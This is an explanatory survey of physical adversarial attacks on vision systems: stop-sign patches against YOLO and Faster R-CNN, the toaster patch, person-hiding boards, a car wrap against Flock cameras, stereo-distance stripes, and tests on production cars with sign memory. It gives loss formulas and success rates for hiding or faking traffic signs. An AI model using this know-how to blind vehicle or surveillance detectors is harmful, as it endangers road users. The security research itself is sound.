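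Lu, Sibai and Fabry were the first of these researchers to publish a detailed attack on a detector, in December 2017. They computed patterns from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and digitally pasted the patterns into other videos, where Faster R-CNN almost never found the sign. Once printed, two of their three patterns had little effect. With the third, which was far more extreme, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller clean sign nearby.

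Even that result depended heavily on the background. The extreme pattern worked best in front of trees, but Chen and colleagues objected that people would also struggle to see the sign there. Against the sky, Faster R-CNN often missed the unaltered sign too. Small stickers mostly failed even in digital tests. Lu, Sibai and Fabry suggested that a detector's search for bounding boxes naturally defends against such attacks.

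The later attacks did better. Eykholt and colleagues tested a full poster and a pair of rectangular stickers on a real sign, filming from 30 feet (9 metres) away until the sign left the picture. The stickers became much less effective once part of the sign was out of view. The short distance is a serious limitation, because a car travelling at 30 mph should already be braking when it is 30 feet from the sign.

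Chen and colleagues tested a longer approach, driving towards an altered sign and a clean one placed side by side in a car park, from about 200 feet (61 metres) away at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the clean sign in every frame. It detected the sign altered to look like a person only once in 405 frames, and it never recognised the other two altered signs in 445 and 367 frames. The comparison with a clean sign makes this the most convincing of the early results, although each pattern was tested in only one drive. The team left its fainter patterns out of the driving tests because they were much less reliable indoors.

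Zhao and colleagues tested patches covering 20% to 25% of the sign, at angles of up to 60 degrees. Their hiding attack worked best from far away. On YOLO v3, its average success rate was 89% at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. On a straight road, the patches hid the sign in 75% of frames at 6 km/h and 72% at 30 km/h. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the figures were 64% and 60%. The researchers filmed the drives with a phone and ran the detector on the recordings, so these are still frame-level results.

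Eykholt's and Zhao's groups also tried appearing attacks. Eykholt's group put stickers on a wall and a cupboard, which made YOLO v2 report stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames from within 10 feet. Zhao's group made a poster with a small pattern nested inside a larger one, so that the centre worked at close range and the whole poster worked from further away. In their road tests, YOLO v3 reported a stop sign in 63% to 81% of frames.

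### Most patterns transferred poorly

For cars on the market, an attack's success against other detectors matters more than its success against the detector used to compute the pattern. The table gives the share of frames or photographs in which a detector reported no stop sign. For ShapeShifter, any stop-sign box counts as a failure of the attack, even if another label had a higher score.

| Pattern | Attacked detector, indoors | Attacked detector, outdoors | Other detectors, indoors | Other detectors, outdoors |
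|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, poster (YOLO v2) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| The same, stickers (YOLO v2) | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, "person" (Faster R-CNN) | 80% | 99.8% | 43% | Not reported |
| The same, "sports ball" | 93% | 100% | 29% | Not reported |
| The same, untargeted | 67% | 100% | 3% | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues, patches (YOLO v3) | 92.4% | 53% | Mostly over 50% | Mostly under 20% |
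| The same, patches (Faster R-CNN) | 75.1% | 67% | Mostly over 90% | 58% to 78% |

Eykholt and colleagues tested transfer only on Faster R-CNN. Their version reported only objects detected with at least 80% confidence, which makes signs easier to hide. They also gave no detection rate for a clean sign filmed in the same way, so the pattern may not have caused all of the misses. The drop from 58.9% indoors to 18.9% outdoors still matters, because a real attack on a road sign happens outdoors.

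The ShapeShifter transfer figures come from 15 photographs of each sign and seven other detectors. The attack did not always transfer, even to detectors similar in design to the attacked model. One version of Faster R-CNN found a stop sign in only one of the 15 "person" photographs, while another found it in all 15. The two versions used different networks to compute the picture's features, but having the same kind of feature network as the attacked model did not ensure transfer either. A one-stage detector with that kind of network found the sign in 11 of the photographs.

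Zhao's patches for Faster R-CNN are the exception. Indoors, they seem to have hidden the sign from other detectors more often than from Faster R-CNN itself, which is a surprisingly high transfer rate. Those detectors may have been worse at finding stop signs in general. One of them, SSD, could not find even a clean stop sign from more than 15 metres away, so Zhao and colleagues shortened its test videos.

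These results overturned several of the critics' conclusions. Researchers could make physical signs that fooled a detector over a range of distances and angles, and stickers on part of a sign could work too. The theoretical doubts about whether patterns could survive changes of view were too pessimistic.

The warning about cropped classifiers held up better. Stickers that fooled LISA-CNN did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, and attackers had to redesign the loss and the simulated scenes to succeed. Zhao's measurements confirmed that context matters. When the sign was on a pole, the patches hid it from YOLO v3 in 92.4% of indoor frames but only 53% of outdoor ones. Without the pole, the outdoor figure rose to 76.6%. Testing a sign without its pole in a laboratory can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it would be on a street.

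The most important remaining objection is that attacks transfer weakly between detectors. Results from a public detector are poor evidence of how often the same sign would fool a manufacturer's closed one, particularly outdoors. Both sides also assumed that a car would rely on a majority vote across frames, which is open to question. Eykholt's stickers hid the stop sign from YOLO v2 in most frames outdoors, but the detector still found it in 84 of 230, and a car that remembers signs might need to detect it only once.

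### Newer detectors

Recent evidence on whether these weaknesses persist is mixed, and most of it concerns objects other than stop signs. *AdvSerial* (2026) computed patches against YOLO v2, a detector from 2016, to hide pedestrians, and tested them on versions 8, 10 and 12. With three older kinds of patch, recall, the share of people the detectors found, stayed above 95%. A new patch reduced it to 63.8% on version 8 and 67.1% on version 10. A patch computed against an old detector can therefore still hide some people from much newer ones, though the newer detectors still found most people.

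*Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which tested printed patches on traffic-light detectors, found YOLO v7 slightly easier to fool than YOLO v8, a difference the researchers attributed to better training methods, including more varied training pictures. Attackers have also improved their methods. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches computed against two detectors at once, so that the pattern depends less on the peculiarities of either. It reports that these patches also substantially reduced the performance of other detectors.

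*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* digitally re-tests a stop-sign appearing attack that has the same name as Zhao's and was computed using the same detector. In 1,000 simulated scenes, the old pattern made YOLO v3 report a false stop sign 98.6% of the time. Its success rate on seven other detectors ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%, with 3.0% on YOLO v11. The 20.4% was on Faster R-CNN, for which Zhao and colleagues had measured about 48% outdoors. The scenes and versions differed, but in both tests the success rate fell steeply when the detector changed.

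The researchers' own appearing attack, which starts from pictures made by an image generator, averaged 82.7% across all eight detectors, so transfer is not always weak. But making a detector report a false sign may be easier than hiding a real one. In Zhao's outdoor tests, patterns computed against YOLO v3 made the detector Mask R-CNN report a false stop sign in 56.2% of frames but hid a real one in only about 9%. Zhao and colleagues suggested that Mask R-CNN was especially sensitive to stop signs, which would explain both results.

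Attacks that hide signs from one detector can also work well against another, at least when they use light instead of ink. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record. Attack images computed against either YOLO v8 or Faster R-CNN hid signs from the other detector about 93% of the time.

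## Printed and patterned objects that fooled detectors

Researchers have put computer-generated patterns on toys, tabletops, people, whole cars and road signs. Some patterns change the label a vision system gives an object, some keep the system from detecting it, and some distort its estimated distance. The two best-known examples, a turtle and a "toaster" sticker, fooled classifiers rather than detectors.

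### The turtle and the toaster

Athalye and colleagues, who developed expectation over transformation, wanted a pattern that would work from every side of a solid object. They left the object's shape alone and changed only its texture, meaning the colours on its surface. For each pose, a rendering program turns the texture x into a picture by calculating

M · x + b

where M is a table of weights for how much each part of the texture contributes to each pixel, and b fills in the background. If a pixel shows equal parts of a dark patch (brightness 0.2) and a light one (0.8), its brightness is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The optimisation uses the same weights in reverse. If brightening that pixel would raise the score of the target label, the program brightens both patches equally.

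Athalye and colleagues made adversarial textures for ten objects, with 20 randomly chosen target labels per object, and tested each of the 200 textures in 100 simulated poses. They then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. They again attacked Inception v3, to which they had full access.

| Object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
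| Simulated objects (average of 200) | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 labelled the unaltered prints correctly every time, so the textures caused the errors. But the test included only two printed objects, and the turtle fooled the classifier more often than the other did. Success also varied widely in the simulations. The makers reported these figures themselves, for a single classifier.

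The turtle still had to look like a turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped that kind of requirement and computed a garish sticker that makes a classifier label almost any scene "toaster". Their program looked for the patch p that maximises

average over x, t and l of log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))

Here A is the picture made by distorting the patch by t and pasting it onto photograph x at position l. Athalye and colleagues had averaged over distortions of one object. Brown and colleagues also averaged over unrelated photographs and positions, so that the patch could not depend on anything else in the picture, and so an attacker could compute it without knowing the scene and post it online for others to print.

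The researchers computed one version of the patch against five standard classifiers at once. They computed another against four of the five and tested whether it also fooled the fifth. They tested each patch size by pasting the patch at random places in 400 photographs. Both versions worked far better than a picture of a real toaster, but a patch that has to work in any scene needs to be fairly large. By comparison, other researchers had fooled a classifier on most of its 32 by 32 pixel pictures by changing a single pixel, with the change tailored to each picture.

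The printed test was much smaller. VGG16, one of the five classifiers, labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker was placed on the table. Brown and colleagues published a video of this but no success rate over many photographs. They also tried the sticker on a phone app running a model they hadn't used to compute the patch, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suspected this was partly because they hadn't restricted the patch to printable colours.

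Other groups have reused the method. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides a set of such patches for testing classifiers, and *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) describes 50,000 pictures with a toaster patch designed to fool the classifier ResNet-50. Both studies applied the patches to image files, so neither shows how well the printed sticker works.

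Brown and colleagues thought the patch works because a classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things. It learns to pick the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the model than any real object. They expected a detector to draw a box around the patch, label it "toaster" and still find everything else. That may be true of a patch computed against classifiers, but *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch computed against a detector that can make it miss all the other objects, wherever the patch is in the picture. This patch reduced YOLO's mean average precision, a measure of how completely and accurately a detector finds objects, from 65.70% to 0.02%.

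### A board that hides the person holding it

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried to hide people from YOLO v2 with a printed board about 40 cm square. People are in some ways harder to hide than stop signs because they vary in clothing, size and pose, turn their backs to the camera, and have no fixed spot for a pattern.

The researchers used photographs of many real pedestrians. They ran YOLO to find the people, pasted the current pattern over the middle of each one and ran YOLO again. The program then changed the pattern to lower the scores of the people YOLO still found. In each round it also varied the pattern's size, brightness and contrast, added noise and rotated it by up to 20 degrees. Because YOLO marks where the people are, nobody has to label the photographs by hand. An attacker could use footage from a particular camera to tailor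 the pattern to that place.

The program minimised

α · NPS + β · TV + L

where NPS is a printability score, TV is total variation, which favours smooth patterns, and L is the detector's score. This NPS is simpler than the one in RP2, since it adds up each colour's distance to the nearest printable colour instead of multiplying the distances to all of them.

Thys and colleagues tried minimising three quantities: YOLO's object score, its "person" score and the product of the two. Minimising the "person" score tended to make YOLO report something else instead of nothing. When they minimised the product, one resulting pattern looked like a teddy bear, and YOLO labelled it as one. Minimising the object score alone worked best.

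They measured YOLO's recall with the patterns pasted digitally into a separate set of test photographs:

| Pattern | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Minimises the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Minimises the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Minimises the object score | 26.5% |

The figure for unaltered pictures is 100% by definition, because the researchers counted as people whatever YOLO had found in them. The row for random noise is more informative, because it shows that covering part of someone's body with a meaningless pattern already hid about one person in eight. Optimising the pattern accounts for the remaining 61 points of the best result.

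Thys and colleagues then filmed people holding a printed board. They wrote that it seemed "to work quite well" but gave no counts of how often it worked. They noted that the holder had to keep the board in the right position and that their patterns did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Weak physical testing was common in this field. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) describes a review that found some papers lacked a thorough real-life test or described it too vaguely for anyone to repeat. Tests of clothing rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or how they wore the garment. Researchers have continued to work on hiding people, including from thermal cameras, which record heat instead of colour. An earlier attack on thermal cameras used small light bulbs, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors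 in Thermal Images* (2026) uses 3D modelling.

### The wrapped Toyota

In August 2026, news outlets reported that a patterned vinyl wrap had hidden a car from a roadside camera made by the American company Flock Safety. Police use these cameras to log passing vehicles by number plate, make, colour and other details.

The wrap came from noRecognition, a project by Bill Swearingen, a security researcher in Kansas City. When Wilmore interviewed him in June for *No Recognition* (2026), Swearingen was working mainly on clothing and mostly in simulation. His program swapped generated patterns into pictures of people in plain clothes and checked whether detectors and face recognition models still found them. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that he had run 31.7 million of these digital tests by August.

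Swearingen presented the car, a 2009 Toyota Yaris, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reported his account that the Flock camera recorded the Yaris driving past but did not classify it as a car. The article noted that this was a single test. The Czech report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, from Centrum.cz, added that nobody had published an independent audit, the raw logs or a complete video.

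A video by Donut Media, the car channel that helped with the wrap, later made the result look weaker. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera saves no picture when its confidence is below 75%. With the pattern on the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had wrapped the windows as well. A driver can hardly use a car with wrapped windows on the road, and anyone looking for it would spot it immediately.

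Testing the unwrapped car first was a sensible control, but a car covered in plain vinyl, windows included, would have been a more useful comparison. Windows may help a detector recognise a car, so without that comparison we can't tell how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from covering the windows. Thys's experiment used random noise as the equivalent control.

The camera also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) summarises an investigation by *Wired* and *404 Media*, based on data that hackers copied from a stolen unit. Software on the device looks for vehicles, people, bicycles and number plates, and Flock's servers then read the plate and identify the vehicle's model. In one case the device mistook a flag patch on a motorcycle's saddlebag for a plate and cropped the image to it. A few missed detections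 are therefore weak evidence that a pattern works. Because the device also looks for plates, it might still record the plate of a car it failed to detect.

The claims about other cameras have even less support. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested but was still searching for one pattern that works across many of them. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* nevertheless inferred from his results on 11 open-source models that the patterns can also fool police body cameras. That doesn't follow, because most patterns transfer badly to other models.

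Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking them. He also sells clothing with such patterns. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier worried that such products are mostly "security theater" and saw no reason to trust them without serious testing.

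### Shapes that evade both camera and laser

A colour pattern has little effect on lidar, so an attacker who wants to fool both a camera and lidar has to change an object's shape. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a program that deforms the surface of a road object, such as a toy car, until neither sensor's model detects it. The targets included camera and lidar models from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

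The researchers digitally inserted each object into a camera image and the matching lidar data. They counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the object, because no rule for combining the two outputs could then recover it. If a car reported an obstacle only when both sensors agreed, fooling one of them would be enough. The measured success rate is therefore a minimum for any car that combines its sensors by a fixed rule.

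They also argued that people would not notice the deformation. They compared driving pictures containing the normal object with the same pictures containing the altered one, and considered them practically indistinguishable because the average difference was 0.10 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. But the rest of each picture is the same, which probably keeps the score low even if the object itself looks odd up close.

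### Stripes that change the distance

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly shifts. In the textbook case of two parallel cameras, the distance is

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 10 pixels means that the object is 30 metres away.

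To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both pictures, and repeating stripes make the match ambiguous. Suppose the stripes on this object repeat every 5 pixels. If the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it may measure a shift of 15 pixels and put the object at 20 metres, or a shift of 5 pixels and put it at 60 metres. The first error could make a car brake for no reason, and the second could make it brake too late.

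The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announces a study by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. The researchers found that such patterns can mislead several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and that a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. In one driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

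The announcement gives no success rates or number of trials, and the team will not present the study until November 2026. The team tested the attack in simulation and with a real vehicle at the university's controlled test site. Rampazzi stressed that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without any attacker. Her group also developed defences, including a change to conventional algorithms that helps them recognise repeating patterns and avoid choosing the wrong match.

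*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes an attack on the same kind of system, using a computed texture that covers an object's surface. One version, the "merging attack", makes the object blend into the background in the depth estimate. The researchers tested it in simulation and with real stereo cameras, and report that it led a full driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. The Florida group's stripes are simpler because they exploit a geometric ambiguity in matching two pictures.

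### The painted wall

An attacker may not need a computed pattern. In March 2025, the American YouTube presenter Mark Rober blocked a road with a lightweight wall covered in a picture of the road behind it. A Tesla Model Y using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, drove through the wall at about 40 mph. A second car, equipped with lidar, stopped. The wall was designed to mislead the car's cameras, so it fits Goodfellow's broad definition of an adversarial example, but nobody optimised it against a model.

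Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. The footage also seemed to show Autopilot switching off just before the impact, which started an argument about whether it had been in control. The lidar car came from Luminar, which makes lidar and had an interest in the result. Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. An older Model Y did not stop for his wall, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware did. These trials are too few and too informal to establish a failure rate, but they suggest the outcome depends on the car's hardware and software.

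### Why a sign gives the attacker less freedom

A pattern meant to hide a stop sign from cameras has to leave the sign readable to people. If it covers both the red background and the word "STOP", the attacker has simply covered up the sign. Chen and colleagues therefore let their program change only the red part, and Ji and colleagues kept to a narrow ring around the border. By contrast, Rober could paint the whole wall, and Swearingen's team could wrap a car's windows when wrapping the bodywork wasn't enough.

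The person holding Thys's board can also turn it towards the camera, while a sticker on a sign has to work from wherever the car is. But signs are flat and all stop signs look nearly the same, which helps the attacker because the program has less variation to handle than it does with people.

In an appearing attack, a poster makes a detector report a false stop sign. The poster can have any colours and shapes, as long as people do not take it for a stop sign. This greater freedom may be one reason why some appearing attacks have transferred between detectors better than attacks that hide a real sign.

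## Hidden signs: tests on production cars

Researchers who test a production car usually see only the dashboard, not the detector's output for each frame. They put up an altered sign, drive past it and note whether the car shows the right symbol. Because the car's software is closed, they must rely on transfer attacks.

Few groups have tested these attacks on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system on the road. In 2022, another group kept a single new car from detecting a speed limit sign. In the largest test, Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, and two worked.

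### One unnamed car

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, computed their patterns against YOLO v5. They altered a 40 km/h speed limit sign because the car they planned to test reads only speed limits. Like earlier researchers, they averaged over random distortions, but added two new ones: blur, to imitate a shaking camera, and reduced resolution, to imitate a distant sign.

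For a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLO v5 computes 25,200 boxes, and most of them have nothing to do with the sign. The program therefore kept only boxes that largely overlapped the sign and, of those, the ten with the highest object scores. It then minimised

c · average of 1 / (1 − P) + ‖x − x′‖²

where P is a box's object score, x is the original sign and x′ the altered one. A higher weight c gives a stronger but more visible pattern. The fraction is 10 for a box with a score of 0.9, 2 for a score of 0.5 and about 1.1 for a score of 0.1. The program therefore works mainly on the most confident boxes without ignoring the rest, a compromise between lowering the highest score and lowering the average.

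The team filmed the signs with phones from up to 30 metres away, in sunshine, under cloud and at night. In a drive at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, the pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 96.48% of 824 frames. It also hid the sign from four other detectors in 71% to 98% of frames, far more than most earlier patterns did. Under cloud, however, its success rate fell to 50% when the camera faced the sign from 25 to 30 metres away. At night, it fell below 70% at 10 to 15 metres, which Jia and colleagues attributed to reflections.

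They then drove a new 2021 car, whose make they did not name, past three signs. The car displayed the speed limit after passing the ordinary sign, but not after passing one altered to be undetectable or one altered so that a detector would mistake it for another sign. The ordinary sign was a useful control, but the researchers reported no repeated runs, and one drive per sign is not enough to estimate a success rate.

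### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether such results hold for cars in general. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked in physical tests on detectors other than the one each was designed to fool: the version of RP2 made for detectors, the patches by Zhao and colleagues, and the attack by Jia and colleagues.

None of the three groups had released its code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They tested each rebuilt attack on the kind of model it was designed to fool. RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of frames, compared with 63.5% in the original study. The patches reached 84.5%, compared with 60.5%, and the YOLO v5 attack 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the later failures, although a copy can match the original on one model and still transfer differently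 to others.

The team computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to cover both one-stage and two-stage detectors. They did this for two signs that could be dangerous to miss, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, which in the United States usually marks a residential or school area.

The four cars came from a list of five models, one of which is a decoy: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which results belong to which car, so they call the cars C1 to C4. C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limit signs, and C2 reads both, which makes five sign-reading functions in total. The team tested six patterns on each function and made three drives for each of the 30 combinations.

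The researchers worked on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to keep the lighting similar. They placed the signs as American traffic law requires. The car could detect an ordinary sign from about 50 metres away. Each drive began farther back than that and continued at 5 mph (8 km/h), the car park's speed limit.

An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. All five functions displayed the unaltered signs in all three drives. The table gives the number of successful attacks in three drives.

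| Attack | Surrogate | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, speed limit | C3, speed limit | C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

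The attacks succeeded in two of the 30 combinations, an average success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were against C2's stop-sign function, where the two patterns worked every time, so the average understates that car's vulnerability. The researchers reported the weakness to its manufacturer.

The results in the original papers were a poor guide to which patterns would work. RP2 had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%, yet one version of it fooled C2 in every drive. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest, 89.8%, and had already fooled a production car, but it failed on all four cars in these tests. Success also depended on the surrogate. RP2 worked only when the team computed it on Faster R-CNN, and the patches only when it used YOLO v5. Without a C2 to test on, an attacker could not have known which combination of attack and surrogate to choose.

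The three published transfer rates average 51.6%, almost eight times the 6.67% on production cars, but the published rates are mostly shares of frames in which a public detector missed the sign, while the 6.67% is a share of complete drives.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all the cars sold by the five brands on the list, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them. Different models from the same manufacturer may use different cameras or software.

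### Cars that remember signs

While investigating the low success rate, the researchers noticed that C2 kept displaying a stop sign until the car had passed it. Many vision systems track an object from frame to frame and can keep tracking it when detection fails briefly, typically for up to three seconds. To find out whether the cars were doing only this, the team designed a separate experiment with ordinary signs.

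The researchers parked the car and showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds. They hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past the place where it had been and watched the display. If the car had kept a stop sign in memory, the symbol would disappear once the car passed that place. If it had kept a speed limit in memory, the symbol would appear there.

C2, C3 and C4 remembered the sign in every trial, even after detecting it for only one second and then waiting a minute. C2 did so for both kinds of sign. C1 never remembered it. The three cars evidently store the sign's type and position and delete the entry only after passing that position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, or sign memory for short.

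Sign memory is useful in ordinary driving because a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign just before the car reaches it, and the speed limit still applies. It also makes hiding attacks harder, because the pattern has to work whenever the car could store the sign. Appearing attacks become easier, since the car may store a false sign after a single brief success.

In their conference slides, the researchers illustrate this with a road divided into two stretches. An attack never works on the first stretch and always works on the second, and its success rate averaged over the frames is 50%. A hiding attack fails because the car detects the sign on the first stretch and remembers it, but an appearing attack succeeds because the car detects the false sign on the second stretch and remembers that.

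### Scoring a whole drive

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two new measures of success. Suppose a car can detect a sign over a distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign. The car covers v · t metres in that time, so the approach contains

m = d / (v · t)

memory windows, each of them an opportunity to store the sign. Let x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₘ be the attack's chance of success in each window. Real values of m need not be whole numbers, but whole windows make the reasoning easier to follow.

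A hiding attack has to succeed in all the windows. If they are independent of each other, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances:

hiding = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₘ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in all the windows. Its chance of failing in one window is 1 − x, so its chance of succeeding at least once is

appearing = 1 − (1 − x₁) · (1 − x₂) · … · (1 − xₘ)

If the chance of success x is the same in each of m windows, a hiding attack succeeds with probability x^m and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. With five windows and an 80% chance in each, hiding succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and appearing about 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2⁵). The old measure, the average over all frames, would give both attacks 80%.

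With equal chances in each window, an appearing attack is never harder than a hiding attack as long as m is at least 1. Since x lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power of 1 or more cannot increase it, so x^m ≤ x. For the same reason, (1 − x)^m ≤ 1 − x. Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality and gives 1 − (1 − x)^m ≥ x. Together,

x^m ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − x)^m

Hiding and appearing are equally likely to succeed when there is only one window, or when the attack always works or never works. Otherwise, appearing is easier. With five windows and x = 0.5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and appearing about 97%.

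The new measures can also change which pattern looks better. Suppose pattern A always hides the sign in four of five windows and never in the fifth, while pattern B hides it 60% of the time in each. A has the higher average, 80% compared with 60%. But with A the car always detects the sign in the fifth window and remembers it, while B hides the sign in all five windows about 8% of the time. An attacker trying to hide a sign should therefore work on the distances where the attack is weakest.

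### Published attacks with the new scores

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the success rates of the three hiding attacks, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory windows of 0.05 to 1 second. They used public detectors for these calculations, not the cars tested on the roof.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | With sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
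| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 and the attack by Jia and colleagues dropped to these low scores even though the attacker had full access to the model. The patches did much better because they started from a higher success rate, and the formula magnifies small differences in x by multiplying the values together. With five equal windows, raising x from 0.57 to 0.87 increases hiding success from 6% to 50%.

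Appearing attacks kept high scores of 87.6% with full access to the model and 64.2% in transfer. Hiding attacks scored only about 13% in transfer. For a hiding attack and an appearing attack from the same earlier study, the one that looked easier when measured per frame could be harder over a whole drive.

The researchers also used the new scores to judge earlier groups' improvements to their attacks. Some had raised the average over frames by more than 20 percentage points but raised the chance of hiding a sign for a whole drive by only about one point. Improving the pattern at distances where it already works fairly well does little if the car can still detect the sign at other distances.

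In the road test by Jia and colleagues, the pattern failed in about 29 of 824 frames, and its effect on a car would depend on how those failures were spaced. If they were scattered, a car might never detect the sign for long enough to store it. If they were consecutive in a video with 30 frames per second, the sign would be detectable for about a second, which was long enough for C2, C3 and C4 to store it.

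### What the formulas assume

The formulas treat the windows as independent, which they are not. Light, weather and print quality stay much the same during one approach, so a pattern that works at 20 metres may be more likely to work at 15 metres as well.

The effect can be large, even for the same attack with an 80% chance in each of five windows. If the attack works throughout 80% of drives and fails throughout the other 20%, hiding and appearing both succeed 80% of the time. If every drive instead contains exactly one window in which the attack fails, hiding never succeeds and appearing always does, though the chance in each window is still 80%. The formula's 33% for hiding is therefore one possibility in a range from 0% to 80%.

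If hiding and appearing attacks are equally likely to succeed in each window, appearing can't be harder than hiding, even when the windows aren't independent. Any drive in which an attack succeeds in all the windows is also one in which it succeeds in at least one.

The length of a window is also uncertain. The shortest time Wang and colleagues showed a sign in the memory experiment was one second, so the cars may need less. If x = 0.9 and a car drives the last 30 metres at 25 mph, the hiding success rate is 75% with one-second windows but below 1% with 0.05-second windows.

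Outsiders also don't know how a car decides to store a sign. A pattern that hides the sign in 90% of the frames in a window will probably fail in that window if the car needs only one clear frame, but will probably succeed if it needs most of them. Treating the share of frames as the chance of success in a window assumes a rule somewhere between these two.

The formula assumes that one successful window is enough for an appearing attack. That holds for the display in cars with sign memory, but a complete driving system may require more evidence before it acts. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which describes an appearing attack printed on pedestrians' T-shirts, found cases in which the detector often reported a stop sign but the vehicle did not stop.

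### How much sign memory explains

The cars' low speed on the roof probably made hiding the sign look harder than it would be on a street, because a slower car has more chances to detect it. A car takes about 13.4 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph and about 2.7 seconds at 25 mph. With the same pattern and detector, one-second windows and x = 0.9, hiding succeeds about 24% of the time at 5 mph and about 75% at 25 mph.

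Failed attacks at walking pace are weak evidence that a car is safe at normal speed. On the three cars with sign memory, the team made 54 drives past altered speed limit signs, and all the attacks failed. If the patterns had worked in 90% of windows, about 13 of those drives should have succeeded, so the patterns must have been weaker than that, at least on average. But patterns that worked in 70% of windows would have produced less than one success in 54 drives at 5 mph, and would still hide the sign in 38% of approaches at 25 mph. These figures are only a rough guide because they rely on the independence assumption and on a distance of 30 metres.

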